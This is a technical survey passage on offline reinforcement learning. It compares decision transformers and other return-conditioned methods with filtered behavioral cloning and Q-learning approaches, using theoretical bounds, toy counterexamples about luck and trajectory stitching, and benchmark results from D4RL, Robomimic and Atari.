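The gradient $\nabla_a Q$ points in the direction that increases the estimated value fastest, and $\beta$ sets the size of the shift. This shift improved on ordinary IQL in many of the eight tasks tested. A plain clone cannot make it because it has no estimate of which direction is better.

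### Recent evidence on data quality

In 2025, *Expert or not?* tested how the best balance between cloning and RL depends on the data. It trained TD3+BC with 12 weights on the value term, using D4RL locomotion data of several quality levels. More weight on value improved results on low-quality data but made no difference or lowered the score on high-quality data. The older conclusion that RL helps most with poor data therefore still held in these tasks. However, Park and colleagues consider the tasks relatively simple, and the data contain no human demonstrations.

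Users often don't know how good their recordings are. *Expert or not?* proposes a score that compares recorded actions with random ones, using a Q-function for the behavior policy. The score rose with data quality and was the best of several measures at predicting the average performance of a group of offline RL algorithms. However, the formula lowers the score as recorded actions move further from random ones, so the rise with quality must come from the learned Q-values. The score also predicts only how well RL will do, which does not establish whether RL will beat cloning on the same data.

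## When does asking for a high return produce a good policy?

On human demonstrations, offline RL often failed because its Q-function ranked actions badly. Return-conditioned training avoids this problem because it fits no Q-function, but it has to learn about actions from the returns of whole trajectories, which can be misleading. A trajectory may have a high return because of luck, and a log full of useful actions may contain no trajectory with a high return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out conditions under which asking for a high return produces a good policy, and built small examples that show what happens when those conditions fail.

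### Three conditions for obtaining the target

Their main theorem covers episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and $H$. It assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to learn the recorded action frequencies exactly. With $f(s)$ for the target return in state $s$ and $s_1$ for the starting state, the conditions are:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, the behavior policy obtains exactly the target return $f(s_1)$ with probability at least $\alpha$.
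- Near determinism: every action in every state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most $\varepsilon$. The starting state may still be random.
- Consistency: after each step, the program subtracts the reward from the target, as a decision transformer does.

The policy's average return then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

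With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $H = 10$, the policy falls short of its target by at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one trajectory in a hundred obtains the target, the bound rises to 10.2, which exceeds the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. The bound is also uninformative with the original $\alpha$ and episodes of 100 steps, because it is 120 and the highest possible return is 100.

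The left side measures the distance to the target, which may itself be low. To come close to the best policy, the user has to ask for roughly the return it would obtain, and the data have to contain that return. For a suitable target, the gap to the best policy is at most $\varepsilon(1/\alpha+3)H^2$, or 1.3 in the example. In a fully deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the gap disappears as long as $\alpha$ is above zero. The maze is deterministic and a third of its recordings return 6, so a target of 6 produces 6. A target of 8 has no coverage, so the theorem does not apply to it.

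The deterministic case also shows why the method can work at all. At each step, Bayes' rule multiplies an action's recorded frequency by the chance of reaching the target after that action, divided by the chance of reaching it from the current state. In a deterministic environment the action leads to a single next state. Because the program updates the target consistently, the chance of reaching the old target after the action equals the chance of reaching the new target from the next state. That number is the numerator at one step and the denominator at the next, so it cancels when we multiply the probabilities for a whole episode. What remains is

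$$P(a_1,\dots,a_H\mid s_1) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\text{return} = f(s_1)]}{P_\beta(\text{return} = f(s_1)\mid s_1)}\;\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $P_\beta$ is a probability under the behavior policy. Every sequence of actions that misses the target has probability zero. The others keep their relative frequencies from the data.

Randomness prevents the cancellation. At each step it can introduce an error of up to $\varepsilon$, and dividing by the probability of the target can increase this to $\varepsilon/\alpha$. There are $H$ steps, and missing the target can reduce the return by up to $H$ points, which gives the factor $H^2$.

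### How luck misleads the method

Suppose an episode consists of one choice between two actions, and the recordings contain each equally often. The steady action always pays 0.9. The gamble pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the user asks for a return of 1, the policy always gambles, because only gambles paid 1 in the recordings. Its average return is 0.1, whereas the behavior policy averaged 0.5.

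In this case, a target of 0.9 solves the problem because it leads the policy to choose the steady action every time. But the user would have to know that 0.9 is the right target even though some recordings have higher returns.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example in which no target works. Both actions now pay either 1 or 0, and the good action is rare in the data:

| Action | Share of recordings | Chance of 1 point | Product | Probability when the target is 1 |
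|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

In the data, the common, poor action produces a return of 1 exactly as often as the rare, good action does. A policy given a target of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, while the good action alone would average 0.9. A target of 0 is worse, since the policy then chooses the poor action almost 99 percent of the time and averages 0.11. The data contain no other returns to use as targets. An offline RL method with enough data would estimate average returns of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two actions and choose the good one.

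A more predictable environment does not necessarily help. In the general form of the example, the good action has a share of $\varepsilon$ and pays with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the poor action pays with probability $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, outcomes are nearly deterministic, but the policy still averages 0.5 out of a possible 0.999. The target return becomes rarer as the poor action's lucky payoffs do, so the ratio $\varepsilon/\alpha$ in the theorem stays near one half. If the good action had kept its share of 0.1, the policy would have chosen it 99 percent of the time. How much randomness the method can handle therefore depends on how common the target return is.

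### A target that is correct and still fails

In these examples the target was either too high or obtainable only with some luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling problem with three actions, each making up a third of the data. The user asks for a return of 1, which the safe action always pays. One gamble pays 1 half the time and loses heavily otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1.

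When the target is 1, all of the safe recordings match it, and so do half of those with the first gamble. The policy therefore takes the safe action two thirds of the time and gambles one third of the time, for an average return of $\tfrac23 \times 1 - \tfrac13 \times 2.5 = -0.17$. The matching recordings include every gamble that won and none that lost, so among them gambling looks as safe as the safe action. More data from the same source would not change that.

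Paster and colleagues turn this diagnosis into an exact condition. Let $z$ be the outcome that the user asks for, and suppose the policy matches the action frequencies in the data given $z$ and the history so far. If $z$ occurs in the data, the policy obtains it in every episode if and only if

$$P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) = P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,z).$$

Knowing that the episode will end in $z$ must not change the probability of each response the environment can make to an action. Conditioning on a return of 1 violates this, because it raises the gamble's chance of winning from one half to certainty. A deterministic environment always satisfies the condition, since the response is already known. The condition uses the whole history because Yang and colleagues found a counterexample to an earlier draft that considered only the current state and action. The corrected theorem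 therefore applies to policies with memory.

The experiments compared a decision transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL) on this gambling problem and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block the rightmost column a fifth of the time. Half of the recordings come from a near-optimal player and half from one that only stacks pieces in that column. A perfect first player can always force a win, but the log also contains wins that depended on the opponent's lapse. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random places and the agent earns 1 point for building a 128 tile. The best average returns over all targets were:

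| Task | Decision transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The highest possible average is 1 in each task. The Connect Four result is uncertain, because Paster and colleagues also write that return conditioning never averaged more than about 0.2 in that game. Their separate test with a simple feedforward network gave 0.24. The gambling result agrees with the theory. Return conditioning did no better on 2048 with the full 5 million steps of data than with 5 percent of them.

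Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to make luck important, so the gaps may be smaller elsewhere. But the usual benchmarks have the opposite bias, because simulated locomotion and Atari games are deterministic or close to it, and an agent can do well by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before. High scores on them are little evidence that return conditioning will work in traffic or conversation, where other people's behavior is unpredictable.

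### Retraining does not remove luck

Upside-down RL was designed for an agent that keeps acting and retraining, but later rounds do not necessarily correct an unlucky choice of examples. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. In the version they analyzed, a command specifies a goal and a number of steps, and training labels each segment with the goal it reached. Desired returns fit the same framework if the state includes the reward collected so far.

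Their example has a single step that ends in state A or state B. One action leads to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, and the other action reverses these probabilities. The command is A half of the time and B the other half. The best policy always takes the action that is more likely to reach the commanded state, and it succeeds 60 percent of the time.

Suppose training begins with this best policy. Over all commands, the agent takes each action equally often. Among the episodes that end in A, 60 percent used the action that favors A, and the other 40 percent used the wrong action and ended there by chance. Retraining treats all of them as correct examples of how to reach A, so the new policy takes the wrong action 40 percent of the time. Its success rate falls to $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$.

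Further rounds change nothing, because the new policy still takes each action half the time overall. A policy that starts with random actions improves from 50 to 52 percent in one round and then also stops improving. More episodes don't close the remaining gap either. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the algorithm cannot approach the best policy whenever two goals are one step away, no action is best for both, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

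The problem in the example comes partly from mixing commands. If every command were for A, the odds of the right action would grow by a factor of 1.5 in each round, and the policy would approach the best one. The algorithm of Srivastava and colleagues mostly uses commands for high returns and keeps only the best episodes, so it is closer to this favorable case than to the example. However, it still does not distinguish high returns due to luck from those due to good actions.

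Small amounts of randomness are less of a problem. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that these algorithms come close to optimal behavior in finite environments that are sufficiently close to deterministic. They treat the decision transformer as a single round of the procedure. Some of their results for an unlimited number of rounds need extra conditions, such as a unique best policy. They also found random environments in which a tiny change in the transition probabilities makes the success rate jump. Their result is consistent with the example where good actions have a share of $\varepsilon$, because the behavior policy in that example changes together with the environment.

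### Why determinism is not enough

Even in a deterministic environment, the theorem requires the target return to occur in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show how demanding this requirement can be with a four-state example. From the start, an agent goes to a rich room or a poor room. It earns 1 point for each step it stays in the rich room and 0.5 for each step it stays in the poor room. If it leaves either room, it earns nothing more. The agent that produced the data chooses each room half the time. It then stays in the rich room with a probability of 0.1 per step and in the poor room with a probability of 0.5.

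Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent chooses a room in the first. Staying in the rich room earns 19 points, and staying in the poor room earns 9.5. Suppose the user asks for 3 points. An agent in the rich room gets exactly 3 by staying three times and then leaving, which has a probability of $0.1^3 \times 0.9$, or about 0.0009. In the poor room it has to stay six times and then leave, with a probability of $0.5^7$, or about 0.0078. The return-conditioned policy therefore goes to the poor room about 90 percent of the time.

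The policy favors the poor room for every positive target that this room can reach. With a target of zero, the policy favors the rich room but leaves it immediately. Only targets above 9.5 make the policy choose the rich room and stay there. To obtain such a return, the recorded agent has to stay at least ten times in a row, which happens in about one trajectory out of 20 billion. In general, the number of trajectories needed is of order $10^{H/2}$, so every two extra steps multiply it by ten.

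Dynamic programming solves this problem with little data. About 5 percent of the trajectories contain at least one step of staying in the rich room, and the Bellman update can reuse that step in every sweep. Each sweep adds 1 to the estimated value of staying, which reaches 19 after 19 sweeps. A coverage measure such as $C^*$, which compares how often the best policy and the data use each action, is about 340 here and grows in proportion to the horizon. The corresponding number for returns, $1/\alpha$, is at least 20 billion and grows exponentially with the horizon.

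This advantage depends on reusing the recorded step. The rich room works the same way throughout the episode, so the learner can apply one recorded stay to all later ones. A learner that kept a separate table for each time step would need recordings of agents still in the rich room late in the episode, which are extremely rare.

### Why infinite data may not allow stitching

In the example with two rooms, an enormous dataset would eventually contain the best return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe another deterministic problem in which it never appears. Episodes last two steps, and the recordings come from two sources:

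- One source always starts in state A. Half of its trajectories move to C, where they always take an action that pays nothing. The other half earn nothing either.
- The other source always starts in B, moves to C and takes an action that pays 1 point.

The trained policy starts in A. The best route is to go to C and take the rewarded action there. Both steps appear in the data, but never in the same trajectory.

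Every recording that starts in A has a return of 0, so a target of 1 has no coverage there. With a target of 0, the policy moves to C half the time. The consistent update leaves the target at 0, and in C that target matches the unrewarded action, so the policy never earns a reward. If the program instead raised the target to 1 when the policy reached C, the policy would succeed half the time, because it would still move from A to C only half the time. Even this would not help a decision transformer that reads the whole history, because no recording that starts in A includes the rewarded action in C.

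Q-learning can join the two steps, as it did in the maze, because both sources pass through C.

The two examples fail for different reasons. If a single policy that looks only at the current state had produced all the recordings, some trajectories would go from A to C and take the rewarded action. In a deterministic environment, such a policy produces every combination of its own actions, given enough trajectories. When several policies produced the recordings, as in most large collections of real data, some good combinations may have zero probability.

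In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) state the resulting limit more generally. If the initial target comes from the data and the program updates it consistently, the policy can't do better than the best recorded trajectory. In their example, an agent stays in one state for three steps, and three recorded trajectories have returns of 80, 81 and 75. Return conditioning gets a return of at most 81, although combining actions from different trajectories would get a higher one. The policy can still do much better than the average recorded trajectory, as with a target of 6 in the maze. Liu and colleagues make stitching possible by giving up the consistent update.

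A neural network might escape the limit by generalizing to returns absent from its training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a point moves around a plane and a wall restricts the routes to a goal. In an easy dataset, some trajectories went up from the starting area and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS, the feedforward method of Emmons and colleagues, did almost as well as the methods based on dynamic programming, while the decision transformer failed completely. The transformer's input included the history, which showed that the point had come from the starting area, so the transformer kept moving it up, as in the trajectories that began there.

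RvS's success on the easy dataset had little to do with the desired return. It copied the usual action until it reached a region where the returns pointed to the goal. On a harder dataset, with additional trajectories that went right from the starting area and away from the useful route, RvS did no better than filtered cloning. TD3+BC also performed poorly on the harder dataset, possibly because its cloning term pulled it toward the distracting trajectories. Using dynamic programming therefore does not guarantee stitching in practice.

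### The same recordings with three rewards

To test return coverage on its own, Brandfonbrener and colleagues kept the recorded movements the same and changed only the rewards. A point with a goal region in the middle of the plane followed a random walk that drifted toward the top right. The dataset contained 100 trajectories of 400 steps. The three reward functions were:

- Dense: 1 point per step in the goal region, falling gradually with distance from it.
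- Sparse: 1 point per step in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.
- Ring of fire: 1 point per step in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it, and 0 elsewhere.

Under all three rewards, the best policy is to go to the goal and stay there, but the distributions of returns are very different. With the dense reward, a trajectory that passes closer to the goal usually has a higher return, so returns are informative even when no trajectory is good. RvS and the decision transformer both did well with this reward, though not as well as implicit Q-learning (IQL). They did much worse with the sparse reward, because few random walks spend long in the goal region.

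The ring of fire was the hardest case. Its area is larger than the goal's, so a random walk that finds the goal usually spends more time losing points than gaining them. Trajectories with a positive return were very rare or absent, and the return-conditioned methods never learned to get a positive return. The data include individual steps into the goal with the correct reward, but in the total return, the losses from crossing the ring usually outweigh those rewards.

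Value learning also had difficulties in these comparisons. The random walks left parts of the plane unexplored, and TD3+BC sometimes became unstable during training. IQL, which avoids estimating the values of actions that aren't in the dataset, was more reliable.

### When a few good demonstrations favor return conditioning

On the D4RL benchmark, Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared two behavioral cloning methods (plain and filtered), two methods based on dynamic programming (TD3+BC and IQL), and two return-conditioned methods (RvS and the decision transformer). They tested a few settings of each method, with three training runs per setting, and reported the best setting. The dynamic programming methods performed best on most datasets. Their lead was largest on AntMaze, where the recorded behavior is very random and a good route has to combine several trajectories. On the larger mazes,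 return conditioning could fail badly. Missing returns and the failure to stitch trajectories together can explain the difference, but luck cannot, because these tasks are deterministic.

The methods ranked differently on pen-human, a dataset of 25 human demonstrations in which a simulated hand turns a pen. TD3+BC was highly unstable there, and the return-conditioned methods outperformed cloning. The decision transformer did best, while IQL and RvS performed about equally well. The decision transformer's use of history may have helped, as memory helped policies cloned from human demonstrations in the Robomimic experiments.

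The dataset had the range of returns the method needed, because the demonstrations were good but not perfect and a dense reward separated the better ones from the worse. The small number of trajectories left many states and actions unrecorded, which hurts a Q-function more than a method that stays with recorded behavior. Dynamic programming recovered its performance when the researchers used 5,000 expert trajectories of the same task. The ranking on pen-human is uncertain because it is based on only 25 trajectories and three training runs, but the recovery with 200 times as much data supports the explanation that the Q-function had too little data.

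### What each method has to assume

So far the theory has assumed unlimited data. With a finite dataset, the trained policy $\hat\pi_f$ only approximates the ideal return-conditioned policy $\pi_f$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the additional loss by

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \;\le\; \frac{C_f}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}.$$

Here $L$ measures how far the network's action probabilities are from the true ones on average, and $C_f$ limits how much more often the ideal policy visits a state than that state appears in the data. The target must now occur with probability at least $\alpha$ from every state, not just from the start. For $C_f = 2$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $H = 10$, $L$ must be about one eight-millionth to guarantee a loss below 1 point. The formula is too loose to predict performance, but it shows that any network error can cause a larger loss when the target return is rare.

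For comparison, they use a result by Xie and colleagues on a pessimistic method based on dynamic programming. This result requires coverage of the states and actions that the best policy uses, but it does not require a nearly deterministic environment, a target return or any high-return trajectory. The network that represents Q-functions must also satisfy realizability and Bellman completeness. Realizability means that the network can represent the Q-function of every policy under consideration. Bellman completeness means that applying the Bellman update to any function the network can represent gives another function it can represent.

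Bellman completeness is hard to guarantee. A larger network can represent more Q-functions, but it must also be able to represent the Bellman update of each one it adds. Return conditioning has the simpler requirement that the network can approximate how often each action appears in the data for a given state and return. A larger network can approximate these frequencies at least as well, although it may need more data.

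| | Return conditioning | Dynamic programming | Filtered cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Nearly deterministic | May be random | Nearly deterministic |
| Data must contain | Trajectories with the target return | The best policy's states and actions | Enough trajectories above the cutoff |
| User must choose | A target return | No target | The fraction to keep |
| Network must represent | Action frequencies for each return | Q-functions and their updates | Action frequencies in the best trajectories |

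The bounds also differ in how fast they improve with more data. Halving the statistical part of the bound takes 16 times as much data for return conditioning. For dynamic programming, it takes 4 times as much with an algorithm that no one can run efficiently, and 32 times as much with the practical version. Neither the 16 nor the 32 is known to be the best possible, so these numbers don't show that either method learns faster in practice.

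Return conditioning trains on fixed labels, which makes it simpler to implement and debug, and unstable value estimates can't ruin the policy. These benefits may matter more than the ability to stitch trajectories together when the environment is predictable and some trajectories in the log are already good. Choosing a high target isn't enough to produce a good policy, because the result also depends on the returns in the log and how much luck contributed to them.

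Filtered cloning shares most of these strengths and weaknesses. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee for it, with the cutoff return in place of the target return. Filtered cloning is also just as vulnerable to luck. In the choice between the steady action and the gamble, the best 5 percent of recordings are all gambles that won, so a policy cloned from them always gambles. In the example with the rich and poor rooms, the filter would have to keep an exponentially small fraction of the data to find the best behavior.

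Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect return conditioning to do better than filtered cloning when the poor trajectories that filtering discards contain useful information about how to act. However, return conditioning may need a larger network, which can cancel part of this gain.

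## Are decision transformers better than cloning only the best trajectories?

Filtered cloning has nearly the same theoretical guarantee as return conditioning, and it trains an ordinary policy that needs no target return. The larger network and longer training of a decision transformer (DT) are therefore justified only if it performs better. On robot benchmarks where the policy receives exact positions and speeds, the two methods usually score about the same, and some filtered clones have done much better than DTs. On Atari, where the policy receives images, DTs have done better than filtered clones.

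### The comparison in the original paper

In the paper that introduced the DT, Chen and colleagues also tried cloning only the best 10, 25 or 40 percent of the data. Across eight locomotion and reaching datasets of medium and medium-replay quality, cloning the best 10 percent scored 56.7 on average, compared with 56.1 for the DT and 39.5 for cloning all the data.

*Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2021) does not consider filtered cloning a realistic alternative, because finding the best percentage of trajectories to clone requires trials in the environment. But a decision transformer user also has to choose a target return, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this can add considerably to the tuning when the right value is unknown.

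The Atari results were very different. Each game had only 500,000 recorded transitions, so the best tenth contained about 50,000:

| Game | DT | Clone of best 10% | Clone of best 40% | Clone of all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Here, filtering made cloning worse in every game. Chen and colleagues suggest that the DT generalizes better because it trains on all trajectories, even ones with returns far from the target. A network that learns from images must learn to recognize a ball or an enemy, and it can learn this from bad play too.

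### How far simple networks get

*RvS*, the study by Emmons and colleagues, compared DTs with feedforward networks and with a carefully tuned version of filtered cloning. These are average scores on three groups of D4RL tasks:

| Tasks | Plain cloning | Filtered cloning | DT | RvS, return | RvS, goal | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 39.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 54.7 | – | 63.0 |
| AntMaze | 16.7 | 41.4 | 19.8 | 25.6 | 53.5 | 50.6 |
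| Kitchen | 51.5 | 36.7 | – | 1.0 | 54.0 | 48.2 |

Filtered cloning, the decision transformer (DT) and the return-conditioned feedforward network scored within three points of each other on locomotion. On AntMaze, cloning only the successful trajectories scored twice as high as the DT. In the four larger mazes, cloning scored between 28 and 42, while the DT never scored above 1. Part of this gap may come from tuning, because Emmons and colleagues ran the DT on AntMaze with its default settings.

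The locomotion results also weaken the original claim that the DT outperforms CQL on these tasks. Chen and colleagues reported averages of 74.7 for the DT and 63.9 for CQL, but they took the CQL scores from an earlier paper. Emmons and colleagues point out that published CQL scores came from an older version of the datasets, which contained errors. When they reran CQL on the corrected version, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine datasets. The table still uses the published CQL scores for AntMaze and Kitchen, although Emmons and colleagues reached only 11.4 and 18.9 when they tried to reproduce them.

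Filtering a small dataset can make the cloned policy much worse. In one Kitchen dataset, every human demonstration completes all the subtasks, so none need to be removed. Keeping only a tenth of the demonstrations lowered the policy's score from 65 to 4. In another, where only some demonstrations complete the desired sequence, the same filter raised the score from 38 to 66.

Wider RvS networks did better on a Hopper dataset and on Kitchen. Dropout usually helped on the small Kitchen dataset of human demonstrations but hurt on Hopper and AntMaze. Held-out error was an unreliable way to choose width and dropout, since settings with nearly the same error on Kitchen had returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

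Emmons and colleagues also varied the target return on Walker2d medium-expert data. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The network imitated either the medium or the expert policy rather than interpolating between them. A high target had much the same effect as filtering out the medium half of the data, but the user had to test targets to learn that 110 would select the expert and 100 would not.

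### When DTs, CQL and plain cloning each did best

*When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compares the DT with CQL and plain cloning, using five training runs per result. It tests them on two versions of D4RL. The dense version gives reward at every step, while the sparse version moves an episode's total reward to its last step and leaves the states and actions unchanged.

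| Data | DT | CQL | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, dense reward | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL locomotion, sparse reward | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic, RL agents, dense reward | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic, RL agents, sparse reward | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic, one skilled person | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Robomimic, several people | 72.2 | 26.5 | 79.6 |

Moving the rewards to the end of each episode halved CQL's score on D4RL but hardly changed the DT's. The DT, like upside-down RL, needs no chain of value updates to learn from a late reward. The change also makes the task unfair to a Q-function, because the last reward now depends on the whole episode and the Q-function is given only the current state. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledged this and also tested Maze2D, a navigation task with a genuinely sparse reward. CQL scored 19.9 and the DT 6.7, so sparse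 rewards alone do not favor the DT. Stitching trajectories together can matter more in mazes.

The amount and quality of data also affected the ranking. When Bhargava and colleagues trained on only the best D4RL trajectories, CQL reached its highest score with about 5 percent of the data, while the DT needed about 20 percent. Adding worse trajectories sometimes lowered CQL's score but never the DT's. Plain cloning did best with the top 20 to 40 percent and got worse as more data was added. Cloning only the top trajectories is filtered cloning, but the main comparison used a clone of all the data, so the DT's large lead over cloning is hard to interpret.

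When an equal amount of data from random actions was added to some datasets, the DT and CQL lost less than 10 percent of their performance on average, and cloning lost the most. CQL was less predictable than the DT. On demonstrations by a skilled person, adding the random data nearly doubled CQL's success rate on the Can task but made it collapse on Lift.

### Longer tasks and random disturbances

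For longer tasks, Bhargava and colleagues recommend plain cloning if the data are known to be good and call the DT a robust choice otherwise. Their detailed results suggest a narrower conclusion. They also trained a transformer without the return input, which separates the effect of the return from that of the network. Both transformers saw only the current step. These are success rates in percent, with the human tasks ordered from shortest to longest:

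| Task and source of data | Feedforward clone | Transformer clone | DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, skilled person | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Can, skilled person | 95.3 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Square, skilled person | 78.7 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Transport, skilled person | 29.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Lift, RL agents, sparse reward | 65.3 | 77.9 | 96.0 |
| Can, RL agents, sparse reward | 64.7 | 48.7 | 92.8 |

On human demonstrations, the return made almost no difference because they all have the same return. The DT's weakness on Square and Transport therefore comes from the transformer or its training. The DT was not robust on the longest task, where it succeeded only 1.3 percent of the time. But when random data was added, it did best on the longer tasks, as we would expect if the return helps it avoid imitating random actions.

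On the RL agents' recordings, the return input raised success from 78 to 96 percent on Lift and from 49 to 93 percent on Can. These recordings contain both successes and failures, and the return distinguishes them. Filtering for the best trajectories would also separate them, but this comparison did not include a filtered baseline.

Bhargava and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by adding noise to the trained policies' actions. With moderate noise and medium-expert data, all three methods lost about the same share of their performance. With stronger noise and medium-replay data, CQL lost less performance than the other two.

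These tests do not cover the main theoretical weakness of return conditioning, which is that a policy can learn to imitate lucky gambles, as in the examples of Paster and colleagues. The training data came from deterministic environments, so none of the recorded returns were due to luck. Testing with noise that appears only after training measures how well a policy recovers from disturbances.

### The reply with filtered cloning

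Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, added the missing baseline to the sparse-reward experiments. On D4RL, they cloned the 10 percent of trajectories with the highest returns. On Robomimic, they cloned only the successes, which made up 244 of 1,500 trajectories for Lift and 716 of 3,900 for Can. They also trained a DT on the same filtered data:

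| Data | DT | Filtered cloning | DT on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL medium | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| D4RL medium-replay | 58.8 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| D4RL medium-expert | 104.3 | 104.6 | 98.0 |
| D4RL average | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Robomimic success rate | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Filtered cloning beat the DT on seven of the nine D4RL datasets. It used a feedforward network with about half as many parameters, and the DT took about three times as long to train. Omori and colleagues conclude that the DT is not preferable when rewards are sparse, and they question whether it is ever preferable for robot tasks in which the policy receives exact states as input.

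The results don't show that filtered cloning is better. If the reported spreads describe the variation among the five training runs, the 2.8-point difference in the D4RL averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If each method were equally likely to win each comparison, filtered cloning would still have a 9 percent chance of winning at least seven of the nine. Two of its seven wins were by less than a point.

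Most of filtered cloning's lead comes from a single dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where it scored 93.5 and the DT 71.6. On the other eight datasets, its average lead is less than half a point. Earlier studies had the opposite ranking on Hopper medium-replay. Chen and colleagues reported 70.6 for cloning the best tenth and 82.7 for the DT, and Emmons and colleagues got 75.9 from their filtered clone. The same method's score can differ by 20 points between studies, far more than the average difference between the two methods.

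The Robomimic difference of three percentage points is also small. Bhargava and colleagues reported success rates of 83 and 93 percent for the DT on the same Can data in two parts of their paper. Omori and colleagues used each policy's best result during training, which tends to overestimate the true success rate. Their DT had a context of one step, so the Robomimic comparison does not test the value of history. They also list a target return of 120 for these tasks, although they define the return of a success as 1. Unless the code rescaled the rewards, that target is far above the returns in the data.

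Omori and colleagues used a fixed 10 percent filter instead of tuning it for each dataset. This makes the comparison more realistic, but another cutoff might work better on some datasets. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a 25 percent filter produced the best clone on Walker2d medium data, while 10 percent was best by a wide margin on Hopper medium-replay.

Omori and colleagues ran no new dense-reward experiments and rely on earlier work for that case. However, their D4RL score of 78.2 for filtered cloning also applies to dense rewards. Moving the rewards to the end of a trajectory doesn't change its return, so the filter selects the same trajectories either way. That score is close to the 77.5 that Bhargava and colleagues obtained with a DT on dense rewards, and below their 83.6 for CQL. These numbers come from separate studies, so small differences mean little, but they don't suggest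 that the DT beats filtered cloning on these tasks when rewards are dense.

### What a success-or-failure return adds

Suppose every trajectory has a return of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the reward arrives at the last step. The return-to-go is then the same at every step of an episode. We can split the training loss of a return-conditioned policy into two parts:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{\text{successes}}\log \pi(a\mid s,1)\;-\sum_{\text{failures}}\log \pi(a\mid s,0).$$

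The first sum is the loss of filtered cloning. If the policy is a table, it has separate entries for return 1 and return 0, so the failures don't affect what the policy does when the user asks for a return of 1. With unlimited data, both methods learn how often each action occurs in a given state among the successes. A policy that sees a longer history also conditions on that history, but so would a filtered clone that sees it.

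A neural network uses the same weights whether it is conditioned on success or failure, so training on failed trajectories can still affect how it acts when conditioned on success. Those trajectories may help it learn useful features of the states, or they may use up capacity and make its predictions worse. The return itself carries one bit of information per trajectory, whether it succeeded, and the filter uses the same bit.

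Chen and colleagues' Key-to-Door experiment is consistent with this analysis. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and gets a reward for reaching a door in a third room only if it picked up the key. The training data came from random actions, which succeed about 3 percent of the time. With 1,000 trajectories, the DT succeeded in 71.8 percent of trials and a policy cloned from only the successful trajectories in 69.9 percent. With 10,000, the rates were 94.6 and 95.1 percent. CQL stayed near 13 percent because it failed to propagate the reward's value back through the empty room.

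AntMaze returns also record only success or failure, so filtered cloning has no extra information in its data, and its large lead there must come from the network, the training or the choice of target.

Dense rewards can give a return-conditioned policy more information. A new recording in the maze might go from the Start to the Junction, walk back and forth to the Gallery twice, and then take the Exit. Its return is only 4, so a strict filter would discard it. But its return-to-go before the last move is 9, which makes that move a correct example of what to do at the Junction with a target of 9. If we moved all the reward to the end, the return-to-go would be 4 throughout, and the good last move would have the same label as the wasted ones. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, the DT's D4RL score fell by less than a point when they removed this information, so the DT seems to have gained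 little from it on those tasks.

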